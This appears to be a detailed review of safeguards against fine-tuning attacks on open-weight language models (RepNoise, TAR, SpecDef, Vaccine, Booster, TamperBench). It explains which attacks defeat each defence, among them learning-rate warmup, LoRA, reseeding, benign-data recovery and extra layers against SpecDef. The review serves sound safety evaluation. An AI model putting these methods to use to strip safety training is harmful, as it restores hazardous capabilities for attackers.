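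| Model | Low rate, 1,000 | Low rate, 10,000 | Middle rate, 1,000 | Middle rate, 10,000 | High rate, 1,000 | High rate, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Extra refusal training | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Stability and ascent terms only | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

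Extra refusal training did not help, and the ascent term without noise held up only against the weakest attack. With RepNoise, harmfulness scores stayed low against every attack. In Qi and colleagues' summary, the model still refuses over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples, but the original table reports classifier scores, not refusals.

RepNoise seemed to reduce the model's ordinary ability only slightly, with MMLU falling from 46% to 45%. The drop was larger on a test of excessive caution, where full compliance with harmless questions that sound dangerous fell from 88% to 71%, mostly because the model gave more partial refusals.

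Rosati and colleagues warn that higher learning rates and more data can still defeat RepNoise, and they give details in an appendix. With a higher learning rate than any in the table, the score after 10,000 examples reached 0.74. The choice of harmful examples also mattered. Fine-tuning on 100 questions from the collection used to train the defence produced a score of 0.06, while 100 questions from a different collection produced 0.74. Adding questions from the new collection to the defence training lowered that score to 0.01, but a developer can't collect examples of everything an attacker might use.

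RepNoise's main results all use one random seed. With two other seeds, the strongest attack in the table reached 0.75 and 0.77, about the same as for the undefended model. The appendix is inconsistent about this, because its text describes one of those two seeds as giving an especially sturdy defence. The main table does not show that the defence failed with two of the three seeds tried. The researchers explain that they left averages over seeds out of the main paper because the method was so sensitive to the choice of seed.

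### Five runs with shuffled data

Qi and colleagues then re-tested RepNoise in their study of how to evaluate safeguards. To see whether its result would hold under small changes to the test, they kept nearly everything else the same: the released checkpoint, the original code, the fine-tuning data, the learning rates and the harmfulness classifier.

The original code fed the harmful examples to the model in a fixed order and generated answers by always taking the most likely next word. The attack therefore contained no randomness, so repeating it would give the same score. Qi and colleagues switched on shuffling, a normal part of fine-tuning, and ran each attack five times with different seeds.

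At the middle and high learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. An attacker would only have had to retry a few times to get this result. The published scores fell within the range of the new runs, and the original code reproduced them once the researchers turned shuffling off again. Rosati and colleagues had reported their experiment correctly, but their single run did not show how harmful the same attack could make the model.

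Changing the order of the data changes the path that training takes through the possible weights, and RepNoise evidently blocked only some of these paths. If it had removed what the attacker was looking for, the order should have mattered much less.

The way Rosati and colleagues chose RepNoise's settings may help explain why the published run was so favourable. They searched a grid of 630 combinations, and their appendix compares alternatives by how well each withstood the strongest attack in the main table. Small changes to these settings ruined the defence. Doubling the learning rate used in the defence training raised the score after the attack from 0.12 to 0.74, and a second pass over the defence data raised it to 0.78. If the attack always presents its data in the same order, a search like this can settle on a model that happens to withstand the attack in that order. This explanation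 is a guess, which Qi and colleagues did not test.

### A standard training library and cleaner data

Qi and colleagues next replaced the original attack code with a widely used training library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and tools. The attack became stronger and more consistent, and the RepNoise model was as vulnerable as the undefended one.

The new code changed more than the library. The original code had computed the attacker's loss on all of the training text, including the question and the padding (filler that brings short examples up to a common length), so some of the training went into predicting filler. The new code computed the loss only on the answer, as fine-tuning code for chat models usually does. It also made the model choose its words with some randomness during testing. The randomness probably mattered little, since Rosati and colleagues had compared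 the two ways of generating answers and found almost the same scores. The experiment can't separate the effects of the other changes, but the original test had clearly used a weaker attack than an ordinary practitioner would.

About 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data for the defence training and the attack, although the RepNoise paper describes its test questions as unseen. It's hard to tell which side this helped, because both the defender and the attacker had trained on those questions. Qi and colleagues therefore built a new attack set of 4,986 examples and a test set of 699 questions, with no overlap between them or with the defence data. RepNoise again made no significant difference. Rosati and colleagues had already said the method would not work on unfamiliar material, but that doesn't explain this failure, because the new questions came from the same family of data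 as the old ones.

### Recovery from harmless examples

For a third test, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 examples with no harmful questions or answers. They tried two sets. One taught the model to adopt the persona of a completely obedient assistant. The other contained ordinary instructions that the researchers had selected with a method for finding harmless data that damages safety training. Training on either set largely restored the model's harmful answers on three benchmarks and took about as much computation as the original attacks.

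The RepNoise paper contains an early sign of this. Rosati and colleagues had tried the obedient persona with only ten examples and rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. The undefended model's score rose from 1.02 to 4.2, and the score for a version of RepNoise rose from 1.03 to 3.4. They count this as a successful defence, although 3.4 is far from the harmless end of the scale.

Qi and colleagues argue that if training had removed an ability, further training on data unrelated to it should not bring it back. Harmless data did bring the ability back after RepNoise, so they conclude that RepNoise had not removed it. They reach the same conclusion about TAR.

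The argument works well for isolated facts like those Deeb and Roger used, which a model can't infer from unrelated data. Answering harmful questions is different because it draws on things that RepNoise deliberately keeps, such as fluent language and general knowledge. The test questions cover subjects like theft and animal abuse, and a model needs little specialist knowledge to say something harmful about those. Even if RepNoise had erased the connection between such questions and compliant answers, examples that teach the model to do whatever it is asked could create a new connection, and its general knowledge would supply the content.

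One could test this with a comparison model of similar general ability that had never learned to answer harmful questions. If the same 100 examples made it harmful just as quickly, the recovery would not show that anything had survived in the RepNoise model. Lee and colleagues made such a comparison with their model trained only on English, but Qi and colleagues did not for RepNoise. They also selected their ordinary instructions for the purpose, so the result doesn't show that any 100 harmless examples would work.

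Direct measurements do little to settle whether RepNoise removes harmful information from a model. Rosati and colleagues trained linear probes to tell harmful from harmless question-and-answer pairs by the model's activations. On an early version of RepNoise, the probes did significantly worse than on the undefended model, which the paper presents as evidence of removal. On the version behind the main results, their average accuracy fell by only 0.003, which could be chance. That small drop is weak evidence against removal, because a model can recognise a harmful answer without being able to write one, and it needs some of that recognition to refuse.

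The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one Qi and colleagues draw. With 100 harmless examples, the rest of the model could replace whatever RepNoise removed. That defeats the safeguard, because it makes no difference to an attacker whether the ability survived or was relearned.

### The limits of slowing an attacker down

Domenic Rosati, the lead author of the RepNoise paper, has since taken a similar view of the early defences. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write that existing methods fail under systematic evaluation, citing both their own results and the study by Qi and colleagues. They applied ten earlier defences, including RepNoise, to hazardous biology and counted the training steps an attacker needed to reach 60% on WMDP. At four of the five learning rates, the RepNoise model reached 60% in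 30 to 40 steps on average, compared with 10 to 30 for an undefended Llama-3.1-8B. RepNoise caused a real delay only at the lowest rate, where the defended model had reached 47% after 510 steps, while the undefended model passed 60% after 93. None of the ten defences held across the whole range of learning rates.

The same paper asks how much any safeguard could gain by slowing training down. In the worst case, it gives the number of gradient descent steps as roughly:

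k = (L · d)² / ε²

Here d is the distance between the released weights and the weights the attacker wants, and ε is how small the gradient must become before training counts as finished. L is the curvature, or how sharply the gradient can change between nearby points. High curvature forces the attacker to use a low learning rate, because larger steps overshoot. Doubling either L or d quadruples the number of steps.

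A defender has little control over the distance d, since useful fine-tuned weights usually lie close to the original ones. Rosati and colleagues note that gradient ascent, the idea behind one of RepNoise's three terms, has not increased this distance enough. They therefore worked on L, with a method called SpecDef that rewrites parts of the model so that its outputs stay the same but its curvature rises enormously. For example, if one part of a model multiplies its input by 2, the developer can replace this with two multiplications, first by 20,000 and then by 0.0001. The combined multiplier is still 2, but raising the second number by just 0.0001 now doubles it. Training steps of ordinary size therefore ruin the model, and it learns almost nothing from steps small enough to avoid the damage.

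In tests of SpecDef on Llama-3.1-8B with a strong enough setting, every attempt to retrain the model on hazardous biology broke it within about ten steps, at all five learning rates. SpecDef itself barely changed the model's MMLU score, but it also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which RepNoise was meant to preserve.

SpecDef doesn't stop an attacker who knows how it works either. Let M be the largest factor by which any of the model's n weight matrices can stretch its input. The researchers prove that an attacker can reduce this factor to M^(1/k), where k is now a whole number the attacker chooses, by adding at most (k − 1) · n layers. With M at 1,000,000 and k = 3, two extra layers for each original one bring the factor down to 100. The defender can raise M with almost no extra computation, but the computation the attacker needs grows far more slowly than M does. In an experiment on a model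 with 360 million parameters, a SpecDef multiplier of 100,000 forced the attacker to make the defended model about four times larger. Raising the multiplier a hundredfold increased that to only ten times, and each training step then took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

Rosati and colleagues argue that this limit applies to every safeguard that works by making harmful training slower. Their proof assumes that the model's other components are well behaved, and they extend it to all such safeguards on the grounds that they found no workable alternative to raising the curvature. The argument covers RepNoise because success for RepNoise meant making an attack take more steps than the attacker had the resources to run. The researchers still think such methods can help prevent people from removing a safeguard by accident and deter attackers with little skill or computing power.

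## TAR, a safeguard trained against simulated fine-tuning attacks

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a method from Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text, checks how much hazardous knowledge this recovers, and adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would recover less. RepNoise, by contrast, includes no attacks in its training and computes its loss only on the weights that the developer releases.

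TAR looks for starting weights from which a model learns hazardous material badly. It borrows from meta-learning, which is usually used to find weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. TAR's threat model covers attackers who fine-tune the released weights but spend much less than pretraining the model would cost.

### The initial safeguard

TAR begins with an unlearning step called Random Mapping. It gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a random direction that stays fixed throughout training. If h(x) stands for the activations that a hazardous text produces and r(x) for the random directions of its tokens, the loss is:

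initial loss = 1 − |cos(h(x), r(x))| + ordinary training loss on the retain set

The first part of the loss is smallest when the activations line up with the random directions, so training makes the model's activations on hazardous text resemble noise. The second part preserves ordinary language ability. RMU is similar, but it works at a single layer and pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards the same point, while Random Mapping works at every layer and gives each token its own target.

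On its own, Random Mapping is as fragile as RMU. It lowered the WMDP biology score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks brought the score back to 61.6% on average. TAR still needs this step, because a version without it scored 47.3% before any attack. The next stage of training has to prevent fine-tuning from recovering the knowledge that Random Mapping hides.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

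The second stage consists of 750 rounds. Each round goes as follows:

1. The developer copies the current weights, θ, and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop, and it produces the attacked weights, attack(θ).
2. The developer tests the attacked copy on hazardous texts that the simulated attack did not use. The tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, is high if the copy has recovered the knowledge.
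3. The developer changes the original weights θ by one step that lowers this loss, and throws the attacked copy away. This is the outer loop.

Step 3 poses a problem, because the loss depends on the attacked weights while the developer can only change the original ones. Write the attack as a shift, so that attack(θ) = θ + Δ(θ). An exact gradient would have to track how a small change in θ alters all 64 steps of the attack, which is very expensive for a model with eight billion weights. TAR treats the shift as a constant instead:

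∇L_TR(θ + Δ(θ)) ≈ ∇L_TR, evaluated at the attacked weights

Suppose one weight starts at 2.0 and the attack moves it to 2.3. If the gradient at 2.3 is 0.5 and the outer-loop learning rate is 0.1, the developer lowers the original weight by 0.05, to 1.95. The method assumes that the next attack would again add 0.3 and end at 2.25. This assumption fails when a small change to the starting weight makes the attack end at a quite different value.

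The developer also uses each inner loop to simulate several attacks. Stopping a 64-step attack early gives a shorter attack, so TAR measures the loss at regular points along the run. To do well, the model has to resist throughout the 64 steps. Even with this reuse, the 750 rounds add up to 48,000 steps of simulated attack for each protected subject.

The six types of simulated attack for biology combined three choices of training text with two learning rates, and all used full fine-tuning.

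### The objective and the retain loss

Both parts of the second stage appear in one objective:

min over θ of λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

E is the average over the simulated attacks, and the two λ's set how much each part counts. The worst-case definition of tamper resistance uses the lowest safety score across all attacks within the budget, but TAR's training averages over six types of attack. The objective therefore doesn't directly train the model to resist an attack that differs from all six.

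The retain loss protects ordinary abilities:

L_retain(θ) = ordinary training loss + ‖h_θ(x) − h_0(x)‖², for x in the retain set

h_θ(x) are the current activations for an ordinary text x, and h_0(x) are the activations for the same text before the second stage began. The second term works like RMU's retain loss. TAR computes both terms on the original weights, not on the attacked copy, so nothing in the objective preserves the model's abilities after someone fine-tunes it.

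### Why TAR maximises entropy

The obvious choice for L_TR is the negative of the attacker's loss, so that minimizing L_TR raises that loss. MLAC (meta-learned adversarial censoring), an earlier method for small language models, used this approach, but Tamirisa and colleagues found two faults with it. First, the attacker's loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right token. This has no upper limit, so training can diverge. Second, even with a cap on the loss, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, but it soon fell again.

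TAR maximises entropy instead, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p_i · log p_i

With a vocabulary of four words, a model that gives 97% probability to one wrong word and 1% to each of the others has an attacker's loss of −log 0.01, or about 4.6, but an entropy of only 0.17. A model that gives 25% to every word has a lower attacker's loss, 1.39, and the highest possible entropy, also 1.39. Maximising the attacker's loss therefore favours the first model, which is confidently wrong, while maximising entropy favours the second. Entropy also has a maximum, which is about 11.76 for Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

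The aim was to hold the attacker's loss at a high, flat level throughout the attack, and entropy did end up high at every step of the simulated attacks. The effect also lasted beyond the 64 steps of the simulation. In one test attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, and entropy stayed close to its maximum for about the first 200 steps. When the researchers varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, longer simulations produced a higher and longer plateau, so a developer can apparently increase resistance by using more computation.

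MLAC, which the researchers adapted to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, did worse than TAR. Its biology score rose from 31.2% to 50.6% under attack, and it had lost more general knowledge.

### The results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Tamirisa and colleagues trained a separate model for each hazardous subject. They ran the same attacks on these models as on RMU and LLMU, 26 of them for biology, and averaged each attack's results over three random seeds. In the table, retained knowledge is accuracy on the MMLU subjects unrelated to the hazardous one.

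| Subject | Retained, undefended | Retained, TAR | WMDP, undefended | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3% | 54.7% | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 68.2% | 56.5% | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 60.7% | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

By this average, TAR resisted the attacks far better than RMU, whose biology score had returned to 64.9%. But the biology safeguard also lowered the model's accuracy on the retained subjects by 12.6 percentage points. A developer can reduce this loss by accepting weaker resistance to attacks. With λ_TR set to 1 instead of 4, the model answered 62.5% of questions on the retained subjects correctly, and its biology score after the attacks averaged 39.9%.

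The researchers also applied TAR to refusals. Here L_TR trains the model so that an attacked copy still prefers refusals to harmful answers. After five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model answered 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Before any attack, however, the TAR model answered more harmful requests (31.4% against 14.7%) and scored lower on MT-Bench (6.3 against 8.1). Qi and colleagues describe the reported benefit for refusals as marginal and re-tested only the version for hazardous knowledge.

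### Two attacks out of 28

The first version of the TAR paper reported an average of 31.3% on biology after 28 attacks. Two of the 28 used LoRA, and both defeated the safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues disclosed this in their analysis, but the two successes barely affected the headline average. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two restore it fully to 70.5%, the average is only about 28%.

Qi and colleagues object to how this average counts attacks. Twenty of the 28 applied the same basic fine-tuning approach to the same biology texts, with different settings. Each variation that TAR resisted lowered the average, although an attacker who could use LoRA would have had no reason to try any of them. They argue that the two LoRA results should have counted most in a claim about security.

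The final version reports results for each of 26 attacks. In 18 of them, the biology score stayed at 30% or below. Four attacks with an unfamiliar optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) or an unfamiliar learning-rate schedule reached between 43% and 53%. The two LoRA attacks reached 68% and 62%. Only two attacks used a learning rate outside the range in TAR's training, and they reached 60% and 61%.

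The strongest attack brought the model to within three points of the undefended score. Like safeguard P in the earlier example, TAR has a good average and a minimum close to failure. The average also depends on the mix of attacks. The 24 attacks with full fine-tuning average about 32% and the two with LoRA average 65%, so weighting the two types equally would have given about 49%.

Each of these scores is itself an average of three runs, so the best run could be higher.

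### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In the first version of the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguard even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Their longest tests ran for 5,000 steps. They later found two faults in their work, one in the data and one in the code, and the final version refers to hundreds of steps instead.

The retain set mistakenly contained much of the material that the model was supposed to forget, so TAR had been preserving some of the knowledge it was meant to suppress. The researchers trained new models on a cleaned set.

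The fault in the code affected how the data was shuffled. The researchers had set different random seeds, but the training library replaced them with a default seed, so the test attacks used only data orders that the simulated attacks had already used. The published RepNoise result also came from a fixed data order, but TAR's test was even easier to pass because TAR had been trained against the same orders.

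With working seeds, five runs of the same 1,000-step attack stayed on the plateau for about 500 steps and then diverged. The revised claim stops there because nearly all of the attacks in the paper behaved consistently up to that point. The plateau may also help explain why TAR stood out in Che, Casper and colleagues' comparison of eight unlearning methods, where fine-tuning attacks lasted at most 50 steps.

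### Repeated runs and a gentler start

Qi and colleagues re-tested the public biology models much as they had re-tested RepNoise, starting with the original code and attacks. They ran three attacks from the first version of the TAR paper five times each, with different seeds. All three used full fine-tuning for 1,000 steps. The TAR paper had reported two of these attacks as complete failures and the third as a partial success, at around 45%.

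For all three attacks, the best of the five runs scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The published scores lay within the range of the new ones, so they were real but came from lucky runs. These attacks ran for 1,000 steps, twice the 500 in the revised claim, so they don't contradict it. The LoRA attacks and those with an unfamiliar learning rate succeeded within 500 steps, which does show the claim's limits.

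Zhang's (2025) MIT master's thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested TAR with both full fine-tuning and methods that save compute by training only a small number of parameters. It also found that the same attack succeeded from some random initialisations and failed from others. A model with TAR was still more resistant than one without a safeguard. This helps against an attacker who makes a single attempt, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can try again from a fresh copy.

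Qi and colleagues then made the attack's success depend much less on chance. They kept the data and number of steps from one of the original attacks, but raised the learning rate gradually at the start, so that the early steps changed the weights less, and lowered it again later. This attack largely restored the hazardous knowledge every time and took about as much computation as the original. Using a standard training library also made the attacks more stable.

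### Recovery from data the model was meant to keep

Qi and colleagues also used the same gentle start to fine-tune the TAR model with none of the forbidden texts, only texts from the retain set, which the safeguard was supposed to leave alone. The biology score largely recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues had also run attacks with such texts, but with an ordinary start and half as many steps, and those attacks left the score at 24%.

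Qi and colleagues conclude that TAR never removed the knowledge from the model. One could object that the retain texts are somewhat related to the test. The TAR researchers had filtered a collection of texts for relevance to biology, and a language model had separated out the passages on cell biology. The retain texts come from the remainder, which may still have contained some useful biology.

That objection can't explain the results in the other subjects. The biology model had also lost accuracy on WMDP's chemistry and cybersecurity questions, although it wasn't trained to forget those subjects. With some settings and seeds, fine-tuning on biology texts also restored these scores. A model doesn't learn computer security from biology texts, so that knowledge must have survived in the weights. This is better evidence of hidden knowledge than the similar experiment on RepNoise, where the model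 could have produced the harmful answers using general language ability.

### A defence that rests on unstable training

To find out why some attacks failed, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss and the size of the gradients during fine-tuning. In the original attacks, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps, and the loss shot up. The researchers suspect that these gradients change the weights so much that the model breaks, and that the rest of the attack then has to repair it. With the gentler start, the spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

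High curvature, which SpecDef creates on purpose, could produce this effect, and a single weight is enough to show how. Let w be its distance from the value the attacker wants, and let the loss be c · w² / 2, where c is the curvature. The gradient is then c · w, and one training step gives:

w_new = (1 − η · c) · w

With a curvature of 10 and a learning rate η of 0.05, each step halves the distance to the target. If the defender raises the curvature to 100, each step multiplies the distance by −4, so it goes from 1 to −4, then 16, then −64, and training diverges. But if the attacker lowers the learning rate to 0.005, each step halves the distance again. The target is still where it was, so the defence works only against steps above a certain size.

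A real model has billions of weights and a more complicated optimiser, but the comparison shows why TAR's objective could lead to this kind of defence. The objective rewards maximal uncertainty about hazardous text in the attacked copy, and a copy that has broken down satisfies it. All the simulated attacks used one of two learning rates and started at the full rate. Weights that make training diverge under only these attacks therefore satisfy the objective, whether or not the knowledge is still in the model.

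Tamirisa and colleagues' own results fit this account. An attack using a learning rate lower than both rates in TAR's training was enough to restore the knowledge. Wherever TAR kept the hazardous score low after an attack, the model's ordinary knowledge was low too, whereas many of the models with other safeguards kept theirs. The clearest example is the version of TAR without Random Mapping, which scored 47.3% on biology before the attacks and 35.5% on average afterwards, so training on biology had, on balance, made the model worse at it. These results don't explain why LoRA attacks succeed. That may have a separate cause, since TAR never trained against them.

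Tamirisa and colleagues consider the damage to ordinary knowledge acceptable because keeping the model useful after an attack is the attacker's problem. A broken model does serve the defender as well as a refusal, but only the attacked copy breaks. The attacker can discard it and train another copy more carefully, so instability is a weak barrier. People who fine-tune neural networks already recognize loss spikes and routinely fix them by starting with smaller steps.

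The researchers warn that the instability could also affect honest customers, who may end up with a poor model if their training data happen to include hazardous material. When they fine-tuned the biology model on harmless economics texts, its accuracy in economics rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. This test used a lower learning rate than the simulated attacks, so it does not show whether customers could fine-tune the model at the rates it was trained to resist.

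### Biology questions in chat format

A safeguarded model should at least lack hazardous knowledge in normal use, before anyone tampers with it. The first public TAR model scored 24% on the WMDP biology questions, about chance. That score came from the standard method, which presents the bare question and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters.

Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama 3's chat format, the format people ordinarily use. The model then tended to answer in full sentences, so they had GPT-4o and human readers identify which option it had chosen. Accuracy was consistently above 45% by either method. Even without the chat format, adding only the start-of-text marker raised the score from 24.0% to 39.8%. The model had kept much of its knowledge, which the standard test did not detect.

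The contaminated retain set caused this. After Qi and colleagues finished testing the first model, Tamirisa and colleagues released a second one, trained on cleaned data. Its score stayed between 24% and 28% in every format where Qi and colleagues scored answers by letter probabilities. It also passed when readers extracted the answers from its chat replies.

### Garbled answers and lost arithmetic

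The second model suppressed harmless knowledge as well as hazardous biology. Qi and colleagues asked it 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and it often replied with strings of unrelated words, code fragments and characters from several alphabets. They measured this with perplexity, which reflects how poorly another language model predicts a text and is low for fluent writing. The undefended model's answers had a perplexity of 3.8, compared with 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second. In other prompt formats, the second model's perplexity rose as high as 92.

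The damage extended well beyond biology. The next table gives scores in per cent. For each test, Qi and colleagues tried two prompt formats and kept the better score.

| Test | Undefended | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K, school-level word problems in maths | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
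| HumanEval, programming | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI, harmful requests answered | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The TAR paper's tests of hazardous knowledge used MMLU as the main measure of utility, and the models lost less on MMLU than on the other tests. MMLU is multiple choice and was scored from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, so the model never had to write anything. GSM8K requires several lines of working, and a model that drifts into nonsense after a few words cannot reach the answer. The 12.6-point loss of retained knowledge was therefore a poor measure of how much usefulness the model had lost.

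The last two rows show a different side effect, in which TAR for biology weakened the refusal training that Llama-3-8B-Instruct already had. The TAR model answered more than four times as many of the HEx-PHI requests as the undefended one. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model forgot part of its refusal training while learning the new safeguard, much as models do during harmless fine-tuning.

The measured damage depends heavily on the prompt format. On MT-Bench, the second model scored 5.3 out of 10 with one format and 2.3 with the other, compared with 6.8 for the undefended model. This might partly explain why Che, Casper and colleagues measured only 1.2. By any of these figures, TAR falls well short of the condition that a safeguarded model should be nearly as capable as the original, so its resistance to attack is less impressive than it looks from the WMDP scores.

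### Patching one weakness at a time

Tamirisa and colleagues think TAR can be trained to resist the attacks that still get through, and one of their experiments supports this. An early version of TAR had failed against an attack that trained on ordinary and hazardous texts in separate phases. They added a 64-step imitation of this attack to the simulated attacks and trained the model again. The biology score after the full 500-step attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The real attack ran its phases in the opposite order from the imitation, so the model had learned to resist more than the exact example. The researchers expect future work could easily deal with LoRA and unfamiliar learning rates in the same way.

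The experiment shows that TAR can learn from a known attack, and the wider gain was considerable, but it is less clear that this can continue. If TAR works by making training unstable, an attacker facing a patch against one learning rate can still choose a lower one. A patch against every rate would have to make small steps fail as well as large ones, and nobody has shown that the method can do this. Each attack added to training also takes weight from the others in the average, and the model has already lost much of its ability.

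Attackers also benefit from timing, because a developer can patch only the weaknesses found before release. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that a broken defence in released weights stays broken. TAR's developers knew before release that LoRA had defeated the first version, yet the six simulated attacks for the final biology model still included no LoRA training.

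## Booster, T-Vaccine and other defences under TamperBench's common tests

Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR for open weights, but several other well-known defences were first meant for commercial fine-tuning services. OpenAI and other companies offer services in which customers upload examples and the company fine-tunes a model on them, keeping the weights to itself. The danger is that a small share of the examples is harmful and the company can't reliably pick them out.

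Vaccine, T-Vaccine and Booster all assume that a company fine-tunes its model on data that customers upload. They change only the safety training the company does beforehand, so it applies the defence just once. They can also be used for open-weight models, because they require nothing during later fine-tuning. But a company that runs the fine-tuning sets the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, and can limit how much a customer uploads, whereas someone who has downloaded the weights controls all three.

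### Vaccine and T-Vaccine

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, compared the activations that safety-training examples produce before and after a customer's fine-tuning. The activations moved further when the customer's data contained more harmful examples, and the model also became more harmful. The researchers inferred that this drift is what breaks the safety training, although a correlation alone can't establish that. Vaccine trains the model to keep refusing while something disturbs its activations:

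min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of safety loss(θ, ε) ]

The safety loss is the ordinary training loss on safe replies to harmful requests, ε is a disturbance added to the activations at every layer, and ρ limits the size of ε. Each training step takes two passes. The first finds the disturbance that would damage the safe replies most, and the second updates the weights with that disturbance in place. Sharpness-aware unlearning has a similar objective, but its ε changes the weights rather than the activations. Compared with ordinary safety training, Vaccine lowered the share of harmful replies after fine-tuning by up to 9.8%, and performance on the customer's task fell by at most 1.8%.

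*Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that disturbing every layer protects a model less well than disturbing some of them. After fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies 23.8% of the time when Vaccine had disturbed all 32 layers, but 14.6% when it had disturbed roughly the first 20. T-Vaccine therefore disturbs a few layers at each training step, favouring those where harmful data produce the largest gradients, and freezes the rest. This also reduced memory use from 34 to 23 gigabytes, little enough for a consumer graphics card.

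With 10% harmful data, the T-Vaccine model gave harmful replies 15.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% after ordinary safety training. With 40% harmful data, the figures were 48.3% and 79.2%. T-Vaccine also did somewhat better than TAR in these tests, but it had lost much of its effect at 40% harmful data.

### Booster's simulated step

Vaccine's training uses no harmful answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, added them in order to simulate what a harmful customer would do. Booster's loss is:

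loss = f(θ) + λ · [h(θ) − h(θ′)]

θ′ = θ − α · ∇h(θ) / ‖∇h(θ)‖

Here f is the ordinary loss on safe replies, and h is the loss on harmful answers, which is low when the model assigns those answers high probability. θ′ is the model's weights after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning, of length α. The bracket measures how much that step helped the attacker, and λ sets how much this counts.

Booster penalises how far a simulated step lowers the harmful loss, regardless of how high that loss is. Suppose the step lowers model A's harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.4 and model B's from 1.5 to 1.4. Model B starts out closer to giving harmful answers, but its loss falls by only 0.1, compared with 0.6 for A, so it receives the smaller penalty. The trained Booster model likewise began a customer's fine-tuning with a lower harmful loss than the ordinary model, but its loss fell more slowly and was the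 higher of the two after 2,000 steps.

Booster, like TAR, treats the simulated shift as a constant when computing the gradient, which gives:

gradient ≈ ∇f(θ) + λ · [∇h(θ) − ∇h(θ′)]

Booster computes three gradients for each training step, and safety training took 1.9 hours instead of 0.5. It still needs much less compute than TAR, which simulates 64 attack steps in each round, while Booster simulates one.

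### What the original tests found

In the main test, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for a customer who wanted a model to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The customer's data had 1,000 examples, of which up to 20% were harmful. They then gave the model 1,000 new harmful instructions and had a moderation model flag unsafe replies. The table shows the percentage of replies flagged for each share of harmful examples.

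| Safety training | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 |
| RepNoise | 1.2 | 20.7 | 32.1 | 45.6 | 55.5 |
| Vaccine | 1.3 | 12.1 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 55.2 |
| Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 25.5 |

Booster was clearly the best of these, and accuracy on the film reviews stayed at about 93%. On Qwen2-7B with 10% harmful data, Booster reduced the rate from 25.5% to 1.6%. It helped much less when the customer's task was following general instructions, where the rate was 36.7%, compared with 40.7% after ordinary safety training.

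A second test kept the harmful share at 10% and varied the amount of data. The Booster model gave harmful replies 3.8% of the time with 500 examples and 50.9% of the time with 2,500. With 2,000 examples its rate was 33.6%, almost exactly the rate of the model with ordinary safety training after 1,000, so in this test Booster roughly doubled the data needed to do the same damage. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness rises with the share of harmful data and call this a common weakness of defences that act during safety training.

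Booster's performance also depends on its settings. The rate after the attack was 5.2% with λ at 20 and 77.2% with λ at 100. It was 54.0% when the defence used 20 harmful examples and 5.1% when it used 50. These examples came from the same collection as the customer's harmful data, although the two sets didn't overlap.

### How TamperBench compares models

It's hard to compare such results across papers. Vaccine's developers measured ability on film reviews, TAR's used MMLU, and each group chose its own attacks. TamperBench, the test suite from Hossain and colleagues, applies the same nine kinds of tampering to every model:

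- full and LoRA fine-tuning on harmless data
- full and LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data
- harmful fine-tuning in another language
- three variants of jailbreak-tuning, a type of harmful fine-tuning
- changes to the embeddings while the model runs

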